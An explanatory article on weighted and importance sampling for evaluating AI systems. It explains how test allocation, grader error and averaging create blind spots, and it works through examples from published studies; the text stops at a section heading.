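# Coverage and blind spots in weighted sampling for AI evaluation

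## What is weighted sampling in AI evaluation, and what counts as a blind spot?

An AI system can receive far more inputs than anyone can check, so evaluators test a sample. In weighted sampling, they give some kinds of input a higher chance of selection than others, usually because they expect more failures there. The evaluation can then miss failures on the kinds of input it tests rarely or never. A blind spot is a failure that an evaluation is very unlikely to reveal because of which inputs it selects, how it grades the outputs or how it averages the results.

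Suppose an assistant built on a language model receives a million requests a day, and its developer can afford to test it on only 3,000. A gap this large is normal. Running a single model through HELM, a large benchmark suite, can cost $9,337 in fees, according to a figure cited in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026), and open-ended answers often need a human grader too. The 3,000 tests have to represent the million requests, so it matters a lot how the developer picks them.

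### Inputs, failures and graders

The input space is the set of all possible requests to the assistant, each together with any attached file and the conversation that came before. The use distribution, *p*, describes how often each input occurs in real use. The test distribution, *q*, describes how often evaluators draw each input for testing. In plain random testing of real traffic, the two are the same. A stratum is one of the groups into which evaluators divide the inputs before drawing from them, such as coding questions, medical questions or requests in Welsh.

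The vocabulary for describing failures comes from software engineering. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) call an input on which a program violates its specification a failure point, and a set of failure points that a change to the program removes a failure region. They avoid the term "fault" because two programmers may repair the same failure in different ways. Their definitions assume that a program always returns the same result for the same input, which a language model often does not do, so AI evaluation needs a looser definition. Here, a failure region is a set of inputs on which the system fails, or fails unusually often. The elicitation probability is the chance that one fixed prompt produces a given behaviour in a single answer.

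A grader, which can be a person, a program or another model, must also decide whether an output is a failure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, makes an important distinction between the true criterion for failure and the operational judge used in its place.

### Three things called weights

Suppose that medical questions make up 1% of the assistant's requests, and the developer, worried about them, gives them 30% of the tests. A medical question's sampling weight is the number that makes it more likely to be chosen as a test. To estimate how often the assistant fails in real use, the developer must then correct for the extra medical tests by multiplying each medical result by its importance weight, *p*/*q*, where *p* is the medical share of real requests and *q* is the medical share of tests. Here the importance weight is one thirtieth. *Measuring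 Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) writes *p* and *q* as P and Q and, like much of the literature, calls the test distribution a proposal. The developer may also publish a safety score in which medical answers count for half. That half is a score weight, and it need not match either the 1% or the 30%.

All three operate together at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, which estimates every day what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the production configuration, in which an item's sampling weight is roughly its number of views times a risk score from a separate model. An item with 10,000 views and a risk score of 0.01 has a sampling weight of about 100, and an item with 100 views and a score of 0.5 has about 50. Pinterest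 is therefore about twice as likely to draw the first item, although it had a hundred times the views. The estimator divides each result by the item's chance of being drawn, which cancels the influence of the risk score. This leaves the score weight, which is the number of views, so the first item has a hundred times the weight of the second in the estimate. A small constant in the formula keeps every item's sampling weight above zero, so any item in the pool can be drawn.

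### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Testing serves two aims that are easy to confuse. Frankl and her co-authors distinguish debug testing, which looks for defects so that programmers can remove them, from operational testing, which runs the software on the inputs expected in real use to judge its reliability. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction formally for physical systems such as cars and aircraft. Falsification looks for any disturbance that makes the system violate a safety property, while failure probability estimation computes how likely a violation is, given a model of how likely each disturbance is. The survey places a third task, finding the single most likely failure, between these two.

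Someone who only wants to find failures can use any test distribution. They can follow a hunch, copy a known attack, or repeat the same prompt hundreds of times. According to the Stanford chapter, a prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% has about a 98% chance of producing at least one failure in 392 answers. Repeating the prompt is therefore a good way to prove that the failure exists, but reporting the 98% as the chance that a single answer fails would overstate the risk almost a hundredfold.

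Estimation requires every unit to have a known and nonzero chance of selection. Kawano and colleagues drew samples from PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which users graded every response, so that responses users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the rest. When they computed averages as if every response had been equally likely to be selected, the bias did not shrink as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less often than 95% of the time. This mistake is easy to make with deployed systems, because the conversations that reach a human reviewer are often those that drew a complaint or an automatic flag, and their chances of selection are unknown.

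A testing method that finds many failures does not necessarily make a system more reliable. Debug testing can find many failures that rarely occur in operation, and the effort of repairing them is mostly wasted. Operational testing tends to find the common failures first, provided that the test inputs resemble actual use. Frankl and her co-authors construct some cases where debug testing does better and others where operational testing does, and they caution that even their simple models behave in unusual ways.

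### What a clean result shows

Suppose the developer draws *n* requests independently from the use distribution and the assistant fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is *r*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

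For small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the limit is 0.3%, so the result is still compatible with 3,000 failures in a million requests. If all 3,000 tests in the budget pass, the result is still compatible with 1,000 failures a day.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it for samples above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when surgeons were claiming zero mortality for new endoscopic operations. The 3/*n* figure is an upper limit and should not be used as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious upper bounds may backfire when people use them in later predictions or decisions.

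In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the company laboratory APIsec Research Labs, Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI safety tests. The table gives the chance that a system with a given failure rate passes without any failures. AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100.

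| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

Clean results are therefore useful evidence. If the failure rate is 1 in 100, 299 tests are enough to bring the chance of a false pass below 5%. If it is 1 in 10,000, meeting the same standard takes almost 30,000 tests, ten times as many as the developer in the example can run.

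These figures hold only if the tests are independent, but prompts in real suites often come from a few templates. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough correction, but clustering always makes a clean result easier to get by luck.

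The measured rate of harmful behaviour also depends on whether prompts or answers are counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts, with five answers sampled for each prompt. That supports an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. The published numbers are not enough to calculate the share of answers, which is closer to what users experience.

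The most demanding condition is that the tests come from the use distribution. If they come from another distribution *q*, a clean result puts an upper bound on the failure rate under *q* but, without a further assumption, puts none on the failure rate in use. Kaur gives the example of a system that fails in only one region, which contains nearly all of real use and almost none of the tests. Importance weights can correct part of this mismatch, but only for inputs that had some chance of being drawn.

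### Five kinds of blind spot

A random sample can miss a failure because it is rare. Suppose an AI assistant receives a million requests a day, and 20 of them ask about a drug combination for which it recommends a dangerous dose. A random sample of 3,000 requests has only about a 6% chance of including any of those 20. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) makes the same point about arithmetic and similar tasks, where a model can score well on average and still have isolated gaps in its ability that sampled problems may miss.

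Weighting can itself create a blind spot by giving some kinds of request too few tests. For example, requests in Welsh make up 2% of use and the assistant gets one in ten of them wrong, but the developer thinks they are harmless and gives them only one test in 2,000. Random sampling would have drawn about 60 Welsh requests and found about six failures. The weighted sample draws one or two and has about an 86% chance of finding no Welsh failures, while users encounter 2,000 such failures a day.

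A failure is **impossible to draw** when the pool contains no examples of it. Suppose an assistant forgets a safety instruction after thirty turns of conversation, but the test pool contains only single messages. The chance of drawing that failure is zero, whether the evaluation runs 3,000 tests or three million. Pinterest's small constant gives items in the pool with low risk scores a chance of being drawn, but it has no effect on inputs outside the pool. Similarly, an evaluation that draws only on flagged conversations can't find a failure that nobody flags.

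A failure can be **drawn in the sample but not recognised by the grader**. For example, the assistant cites a court ruling that does not exist, and a grading model that cannot look it up passes the answer. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) measures this error as the false negative rate, the share of unsafe outputs that a grader classes as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that language models are unreliable graders of how well other models withstand attack. If the grader recognises only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 1,000 tests with no recorded failures doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

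*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance in scores on 141 safety items to the panel of three grading models, and less than 0.5% to the wording of prompts. Adding graders would reduce the variance from the panel, but it would not expose mistakes that the graders share. Finding those requires outside evidence about the right answer. False positives do the most harm to estimates of rare failures. Dobi and colleagues point out that when one item in 1,000 breaks the rules and the grader wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, about half of all recorded violations are false.

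**Failures can be recognised but averaged away.** Suppose an assistant fails on 40% of questions about doses for kidney patients, which make up 1% of requests, and on 0.6% of everything else. The developer reports a success rate of 99%. Even if every failure in the sample is found and graded correctly, that figure doesn't show where the failures are concentrated. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes full-sample accuracy as a weighted average dominated by the largest groups. In medical imaging, this problem is called hidden stratification, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model with high overall accuracy that consistently misses a rare but aggressive subtype of cancer. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) measured a milder case, in which two systems for inflecting Japanese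 verbs reached 97.98% and 97.73% accuracy but their errors clustered in a few uncommon verb classes.

Reporting each stratum separately helps only if each one contains enough tests, and a random sample may not provide them. Of 3,000 random tests, about 30 would concern doses for kidney patients, and even if none of those failed, the upper limit on the failure rate there would be roughly 10%. Lowering that limit to 0.3% by random sampling alone would take about 100,000 tests, nearly all of them on other subjects.

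## How does weighting find rare failures with fewer tests?

An evaluator who has some idea where a system fails can run more tests there and then correct the result for the uneven sampling. This finds failures faster than plain random sampling. It can also estimate the overall failure rate with fewer tests, but this improvement is usually smaller than the one in finding failures, and the allocation of tests that finds the most failures rarely gives the best estimate.

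Take an assistant with a filter that flags 1% of its requests as risky. Flagged requests fail 5% of the time and routine requests 0.01% of the time, so the overall failure rate is

0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000599, or about 0.06%.

The developer can run 2,000 tests. Plain random sampling would draw about 20 flagged requests and find 1.2 failures on average, and about 30% of such samples would contain no failures. If the developer instead runs 1,000 tests on each group, the average rises to about 50 failures, nearly all of them in the flagged group.

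### Correcting for uneven sampling

Fifty failures in 2,000 tests is a rate of 2.5%, about 42 times the true one. The importance weight *p*/*q* corrects this. Flagged requests make up 1% of use and 50% of the tests, so each flagged result has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each routine result has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The 50 flagged failures now count as one, and the routine group adds 0.2 on average. The corrected total is 1.2 failures in 2,000 tests, which is the true rate.

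The same correction works for almost any test distribution. Let *f*(*x*) be the chance that the system fails on input *x*. The failure rate in use is then

μ = Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*).

The evaluator draws *n* inputs from *q*, records *c* = 1 for a failure and *c* = 0 for a pass, and averages *c* × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the tests. This average is the importance sampling estimate. The expected value of each term is

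Σ *q*(*x*) × *f*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*) = μ.

The test distribution *q* cancels, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repeated evaluations it averages to the true rate. This holds only if *q*(*x*) is positive for every input that both occurs in use and sometimes fails, because an input that the evaluator never draws contributes nothing to the sum. Statisticians call this the support condition.

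The condition allows an evaluator to skip every input on which the system never fails, but evaluators seldom know which inputs those are. If the developer in the example tested only flagged requests, the estimate would settle at 0.05% no matter how many tests the developer ran, because it would leave out every failure on unflagged requests.

### The best possible test distribution

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single evaluation. How far it tends to stray depends on its variance, which for independent draws is

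(1/*n*) × [Σ *p*(*x*)² *f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) − μ²].

An input adds a lot to this sum if it is common in use, sometimes causes a failure and rarely appears in the tests. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that the variance is smallest when *q*(*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*) × √*f*(*x*).

In the simplest case, each input either always fails or never does. The square root then makes no difference, and the best *q* draws only failing inputs, in proportion to how often they occur in use. Every test fails and has the same importance weight, exactly μ, so a single test would give the true failure rate.

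Nobody can build this distribution in advance, because that requires knowing every failing input and their total probability, which is what the evaluator wants to estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Practical methods start from a rough guess at the distribution and improve it.

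The square root matters when failures are partly random. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* omits it and gives the best *q* as proportional to *p* × *f*, which is correct only if each input always fails or never fails. In the example, the developer knows only which group a request belongs to, so failures within a group look random. With the square root, the flagged group gets about 18% of the tests. Without it, the group would get about 83%, and the estimate would be no more precise than one from plain random sampling.

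### Why most of the tests go to the routine group

Survey statisticians reach nearly the same answer by another route. In stratified sampling, the evaluator fixes the number of tests in each group, measures each group's failure rate and adds the rates up in proportion to the groups' shares of use. If group *h* has share *W*, failure rate *r* and *n* tests, it adds *W*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* to the variance of the total. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when each group's number of tests is proportional to

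*W* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)).

This rule is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. The square root is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result in the group. In the example, the rule gives 361 tests to flagged requests and 1,639, or about 82%, to routine ones.

Flagged requests fail 500 times as often as routine ones, but their results are only about 22 times as variable, with a standard deviation of 0.218 compared with 0.010. Because the routine group is 99 times as large, it gets about 4.5 tests for every flagged one (99 ÷ 22).

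With an even split, most of the uncertainty in the overall failure rate comes from the routine tests. After 1,000 flagged tests, the developer knows the failure rate on flagged requests to within about 0.7 percentage points. Flagged requests are only 1% of use, so this error shrinks to 0.007 points in the overall rate. A single failure among the 1,000 routine tests would add 0.099 points to the estimate, more than the entire true rate, and there is about a 10% chance of at least one. More flagged tests would do very little to reduce that uncertainty.

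| Allocation | Flagged tests | Routine tests | Expected failures | Standard error (true rate 0.060%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random | about 20 | about 1,980 | 1.2 | 0.055% |
| Neyman | 361 | 1,639 | 18 | 0.027% |
| Even split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.032% |
| Nine in ten flagged | 1,800 | 200 | 90 | 0.070% |

The even split finds 42 times as many failures as plain sampling, but its estimate is as precise as one from about 5,800 plain tests. Neyman allocation finds fewer failures than the even split, but its estimate is as precise as one from about 8,200 plain tests. Giving nine tests in ten to flagged requests finds the most failures of any method in the table, but its estimate is less precise than the one from plain sampling. Leaning heavily towards the flagged group therefore suits a developer who wants examples to repair, but not one who has to report a failure rate.

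Even the Neyman estimate is rough, with a standard error almost half the true rate. About 85% of such samples would contain no routine failures. A developer who worked out the error from one of these samples alone would treat the routine group as perfectly reliable and report far too narrow a range.

Neyman allocation also depends on failure rates that the evaluator does not yet have. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces these rates with signals from other models, called surrogates. The method groups test items by semantic entropy, a measure of how much a surrogate's answers to the same question vary in meaning, and uses the same surrogates to decide how many items to test in each group. Across several language and multimodal benchmarks, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling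 and saved 22.9% of the test budget on average. The fourfold saving in the example is much larger, probably because its two groups differ sharply in size and failure rate.

### Learning where a model fails

Kim and colleagues, in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use test results to find where failures are concentrated. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Plain sampling needs about ten million tests to measure a failure rate that low with a standard error of one in a million.

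The experiments used nine templates based on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Each template has blanks for names, objects and numbers, which give about 100,000 possible versions. The use distribution *p* is uniform over these versions, so the failure rates describe the templates, not real traffic. The model answers each version several times and is scored on its majority answer, with ties counted as failures.

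Failures turned out to be highly concentrated:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had trouble with a problem about mixing sugar and water. In 86% of its failures the number of cups in the ratio was 1, a value that appears in one version in 15. The model often made a needless conversion from cups to teaspoons.
- gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, failed on a problem about juggling balls. The fraction 2/7 appeared in 82% of the failures, although it is one of 31 possible fractions. In one case the model worked out two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.
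- Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed on a problem about harvesting fruit, and 81% of those failures involved a field of 35 units, one of nine possible sizes.

To exploit this pattern, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, an older technique from rare-event simulation that adjusts a test distribution step by step until it resembles the distribution of failures. It works as follows:

1. Give every possible value of every blank the same probability.
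2. Draw between 500 and 100,000 versions from the current distribution and record which ones the model gets wrong.
3. If there are no failures, leave the distribution unchanged and draw again.
4. Otherwise, work out how often each value appears among the failures. Count each failure by its importance weight, so that values the method already favours do not gain from being drawn more often.
5. Move each probability a tenth of the way towards that frequency.
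6. After ten rounds, mix the result with the original uniform distribution, which makes up 10%, 30% or 50% of the mixture. Every version then has some chance of being drawn.
7. Estimate the failure rate by importance sampling, reusing the tests from the earlier rounds.

For the juggling problem, the fraction 2/7 starts with a probability of about 3%. If 82% of the weighted failures contain it, one round raises its probability to about 11%, and ten rounds raise it to about 55%. The small steps prevent a few early failures from dominating the distribution.

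Because the method adjusts each blank separately, it can learn that 35 and 43 are both linked to failures, but not that they cause failures only together. As a result, it also tests versions that contain just one of them. In a simulation of a pendulum that could fall to either side, Delecki and colleagues found that a version of the method learned about falls to only one side and underestimated the failure rate.

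### How many tests the method saved

Kim and colleagues measured the saving by dividing the number of tests plain sampling needs by the number weighted sampling needs for a confidence interval of the same width. The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the fruit problem, and it fell to between 83-fold and 85-fold with a larger uniform share in the mixture. For every other combination of model and problem, the saving was at most about 17-fold. With the smallest uniform share, the median saving was about 2-fold when each model used its lowest number of votes and about 4.6-fold when it used its highest. In a few settings, weighting was slightly worse than plain sampling.

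| Model and problem | Votes | Failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit | 4 | 0.87% | 1.1× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit | 16 | 0.095% | 156× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, popcorn | 16 | 2.6% | 1.0× |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fish length | 4 | 0.15% | 3.7× |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fish length | 16 | 0.061% | 16× |
| gpt-oss-20b, juggling | 24 | 0.034% | 4.5× |

The number of votes explains much of the variation. A model's correct answers usually outvote its occasional slips, so the failures that remain are on questions it repeatedly gets wrong. On the fruit problem, 16 votes removed nearly all of Gemini's failures except those involving 35 × 43, a multiplication that appears in only one of every 540 versions. Failures tied to a single multiplication are among the easiest patterns for the method to learn.

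The savings therefore apply when the final answer is chosen by a vote among the model's answers, while most users receive a single answer without a vote. Kim and colleagues expect the method to be less effective without voting, and they report no savings from that setting. They also count each version as one test, however many answers the model gives, so a test with 16 votes requires 16 answers.

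More precise estimates can distinguish between models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On the fish problem with 16 votes, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but Qwen's failure rate of 0.061% was about 2.4 times that of gpt-oss.

An ordinary evaluator should expect smaller savings than the experiment reported. Kim and colleagues tried many sample sizes and reported the savings from the best combinations, which someone running a single evaluation would have to guess. They also tested each setting on 100 samples and kept it only if 98% to 100% of the 99% intervals contained a reference value, which they calculated from a billion draws from answers generated in advance. An evaluator cannot repeat this check without a reference value, which would already give them the failure rate.

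The models were also small, because of the cost, and the lowest measured failure rate above zero was about 0.017%, or 17 times the five-nines limit. Nine of the 27 combinations of model and template produced no failures in about 100,000 versions, and Kim and colleagues left them out of the comparison of savings. For these combinations, they report an upper limit of 0.00053%, which is within the five-nines range but comes from the ordinary calculation for a sample with no failures. The cross-entropy method contributed nothing to that result because it can't start learning until it finds a failure.

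This limitation matters most for very reliable systems. Until a test finds a failure, the method is plain random sampling. If one version in 100,000 fails, a round of 500 tests has about a 0.5% chance of including a failure, and ten rounds have about a 5% chance.

### Starting before the first failure

One remedy is to measure how close each test came to failing. Corso and colleagues describe a version of the cross-entropy method for simulated cars and aircraft that uses a moving threshold. It may begin by treating the closest 10% of approaches between a car and a pedestrian as collisions and learning from those. It then tightens the threshold each round until only real collisions count. This is not possible for a maths answer marked only right or wrong, because the mark doesn't show how close the answer came to failing.

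Some faults in language models do come in degrees, such as answers that run on far too long or repeat themselves. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied these in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method keeps the prompts with the worst results, varies them, discards any variation that falls below the current threshold and then raises the threshold. It multiplies the proportions that pass each stage to estimate the probability of reaching the target. If 10% of prompts pass the first threshold, 10% of the next set pass the second and 30% of the last set reach the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

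Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts were strings of tokens generated from random numbers using another model, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of that model. They present the results as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as failure rates in deployment. Importance sampling can also be applied to a model's answers to one fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable estimates in this setting from about a tenth of the usual number of samples.

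Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, had already faced the shortage of failures in 2018. They tested two kinds of agent, programs that learn to act by trial and error. One drove a simulated car and failed if the car hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body and failed if the body fell over. A typical agent of the second kind failed about once in 110,000 attempts. Training it had taken fewer than 300,000 attempts, so finding enough failures to learn from would have taken more attempts than the training itself.

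Uesato and colleagues learned from weaker versions of the same agent. The agent had failed much more often during training, and the training records already existed. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the initial pose, and from how far training had progressed. The predictor only had to rank the starting conditions roughly correctly. It could get the final agent's failure rate wrong, because an error that multiplies every prediction by the same amount does not change which conditions it favours.

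They then used the predictor in two ways. To find a failure, they drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses at random, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they drew starting conditions from the usual distribution and accepted each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. A condition with a predicted risk of 1% was therefore a tenth as likely to be accepted as one with a predicted risk of 100%. They used importance weights to correct the estimate for this uneven sampling.

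| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one driving failure | 1,000 attempts | 5 | 198× |
| Find one fall | 110,000 attempts | 33 | 3,100× |
| Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 attempts | 750 | 14× |
| Estimate the rate of falls | 510,000 attempts | 15,000 | 34× |

The search figures are medians over five agents, and the estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. As in the example of the flagged requests, the savings are far smaller for estimation than for search, because a search can stop at the first bad track but an estimate has to account for all of them.

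The predictor also helped choose between agents. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the body-controlling agent, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Using the predictor, they chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen, on average, with random testing.

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. This held well enough in both simulations, but there were signs of how it could break down. A simpler search, which only retried starting conditions that had caused failures in training, found no failures for one of the body-controlling agents, because that agent had learned to handle those poses but still failed on others. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the weighted ones and using the random estimate if the random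 tests find at least several failures. At worst, this takes twice as many tests as random testing alone.

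## What happens when the weights miss a region where the system fails?

When evaluators put most of their tests in the wrong place, a search for failures will probably find nothing. The effect on an estimate of the failure rate can be worse, because the estimate can be several times too low and still have a narrow confidence interval, and the usual statistical checks may not reveal the error.

### When a search looks in the wrong place

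Suppose a pool contains 1,000 inputs, of which the developer considers 50 suspect and 950 routine. The system fails on 20 of them, but the developer doesn't know which. The developer has a budget of ten tests, and each input goes back into the pool after its test.

If the developer draws ten tests uniformly from the whole pool, each has a 2% chance of failing, and the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 18%. If the developer instead runs nine suspect tests and one routine test, the chance depends on where the failures are. If all 20 failures are suspect inputs, each suspect test has a 40% chance of failing, and the developer has a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If all 20 are routine inputs, only the routine test can find one, with a 2% chance.

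Most real cases lie somewhere in between:

| Suspect inputs among the 20 failures | Chance of finding a failure with nine suspect tests and one routine test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 20 | 99% |

If one failure is in the suspect group, both groups fail 2% of the time and the weighted search does exactly as well as uniform drawing; if two or more are, the weighted search does better. Weighting therefore helps even if the developer's suspicions are only slightly better than chance. Even if the failures are either all suspect or all routine, weighting is the better choice once the developer thinks there is a one-in-six chance that they are all suspect.

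However, a search counts as successful in the table if it finds any failure. If ten failures are suspect and ten are routine, the weighted search finds at least one failure 87% of the time, but it finds a routine failure only 1% of the time. Uniform drawing finds a routine failure almost 10% of the time. After a successful weighted search, the developer could repair the suspect failures without any sign that the other ten exist. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem with automated searches, which may converge on a single kind of failure, such as the most likely one or the first one found.

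### Random testing and partition testing

Software engineers have studied this choice since the 1980s. In partition testing, a tester divides the possible inputs into groups and tests at least one input from each. The groups might correspond to the different paths through a program's code. Random testing uses no knowledge of the program. Simulations in *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (Duran and Ntafos, 1984) suggested that random testing may often be more cost-effective, although many engineers had expected partition testing to work better.

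Partition testing works perfectly when the inputs in each group either all fail or all pass, because one test then shows whether the whole group fails. Real groups are usually mixed. If they also differ in size, a tester who runs the same number of tests on each will test the large groups less than random sampling would, and may miss failures there.

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, analysed which conditions affect how well partition testing detects faults. *Practical Considerations In Using Partition Testing* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 1995) summarises one of their results, that partition testing is more effective than random testing if all groups are the same size and receive the same number of tests. Chen and Yu later extended this to groups of different sizes, if each group receives tests in proportion to its size. Proportional allocation can tie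 with random testing, so strictly it is never worse rather than always better.

The reason is a standard inequality. Suppose group *h* contains a share *W<sub>h</sub>* of the inputs, fails at rate *r<sub>h</sub>* and receives *nW<sub>h</sub>* of the *n* tests. The chance that every test passes is

[Π (1 − *r<sub>h</sub>*)<sup>*W<sub>h</sub>*</sup>]<sup>*n*</sup>.

The expression in brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the groups' pass rates, so it can't exceed the arithmetic mean with the same weights, which is the overall pass rate, 1 − *r*. Random testing misses every failure with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so proportional allocation is no more likely to miss them all. The two probabilities are equal only when every group has the same failure rate. In AI evaluation, a group's size is its share of real use, and the result holds if evaluators draw inputs within each group in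 proportion to how often users send them.

The developer with ten tests can't follow this rule, because the suspect group would get half a test. With 20 tests, the suspect group would get one and the routine group would get 19. Uniform drawing would find a failure 33% of the time. Proportional allocation would find one 40% of the time if all the failures were suspect, and still 33% of the time if they were all routine. The guarantee holds wherever the failures are, but the benefit is small. The nine-to-one split offers a much larger gain because it departs from the rule and gives 90% of the tests to 5% of the inputs.

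In *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, Nair, James and colleagues (1998) argued that some of the earlier conclusions against partition testing were wrong. The results are compatible because they assume different things about the groups and how the tester divides the tests among them. An uneven division can beat random testing by a wide margin if the tester is right about where the system is likely to fail, and can do much worse than random testing if the tester is wrong.

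### How an unbiased estimate can be wrong almost every time

Suppose the developer with ten tests wants to estimate the failure rate, which is 2%, and all 20 failures occur on routine inputs. The single routine test represents 95% of the inputs. If it passes, which happens 98% of the time, the estimated failure rate is zero. If it fails, the estimate is 95%. These results average exactly 2%, so the estimate is unbiased, but no single evaluation gives a figure close to 2%.

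Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that the same problem can happen even with a large sample that looks reliable. In their theorem, a single number *X* describes each input and follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero. The system fails when *X* is very high or very low. The evaluator knows only about the high failures and draws tests from a bell curve of the same width centred on them.

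Suppose the system fails when *X* is at least 3 or at most −2.4, and the evaluator centres the tests on 3:

| | High failures (*X* ≥ 3) | Low failures (*X* ≤ −2.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in real use | 0.00135 | 0.00820 |
| Chance that a test lands there | 1 in 2 | 1 in 30 million |
| Importance weight at the edge of the region | 0.011 | about 120,000 |

The true failure rate is 0.00135 + 0.00820, or about 0.00955. If the evaluator runs 10,000 tests, about 5,000 of them fail, almost certainly all on the high side. After correction with importance weights, the estimate is close to 0.00135. The standard error calculated from the sample is about 2% of the estimate, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.00130 to 0.00140. The true rate is seven times the estimate and about 330 standard errors away from it.

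This design meets the support condition because every value of *X* has some chance of selection, but for the low failures that chance is too small to matter in practice. About one evaluation in 3,000 would include a low failure. That single test would add at least 12 to the estimate, giving an impossible failure rate of more than 1,200%. The estimate is unbiased only because these rare results, which are far too high, balance the thousands that are too low.

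With 10,000 tests, plain random sampling would find about 95 failures and estimate the failure rate with a standard error of about 10% of that rate. The weighted design would need more than six billion tests to be equally precise. With 10,000 tests, its true standard error is about 0.77, roughly 31,000 times the standard error calculated from a typical sample.

The theorem covers a high threshold γ and a low threshold −*k*γ, where *k* is between 0 and 3. As γ increases, failures become rarer, and the true variance of each test's result grows exponentially relative to the square of the failure rate. Unless the number of tests also grows exponentially, the estimate is very probably close to the rate of high failures alone. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) shows that the error calculated from the sample grows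 much more slowly, so the estimate looks successful to the evaluator. The underestimate is especially serious when *k* is below 1, as it is in the example, because the missed low failures are then more common than the high ones.

### Learned weights can make the same mistake

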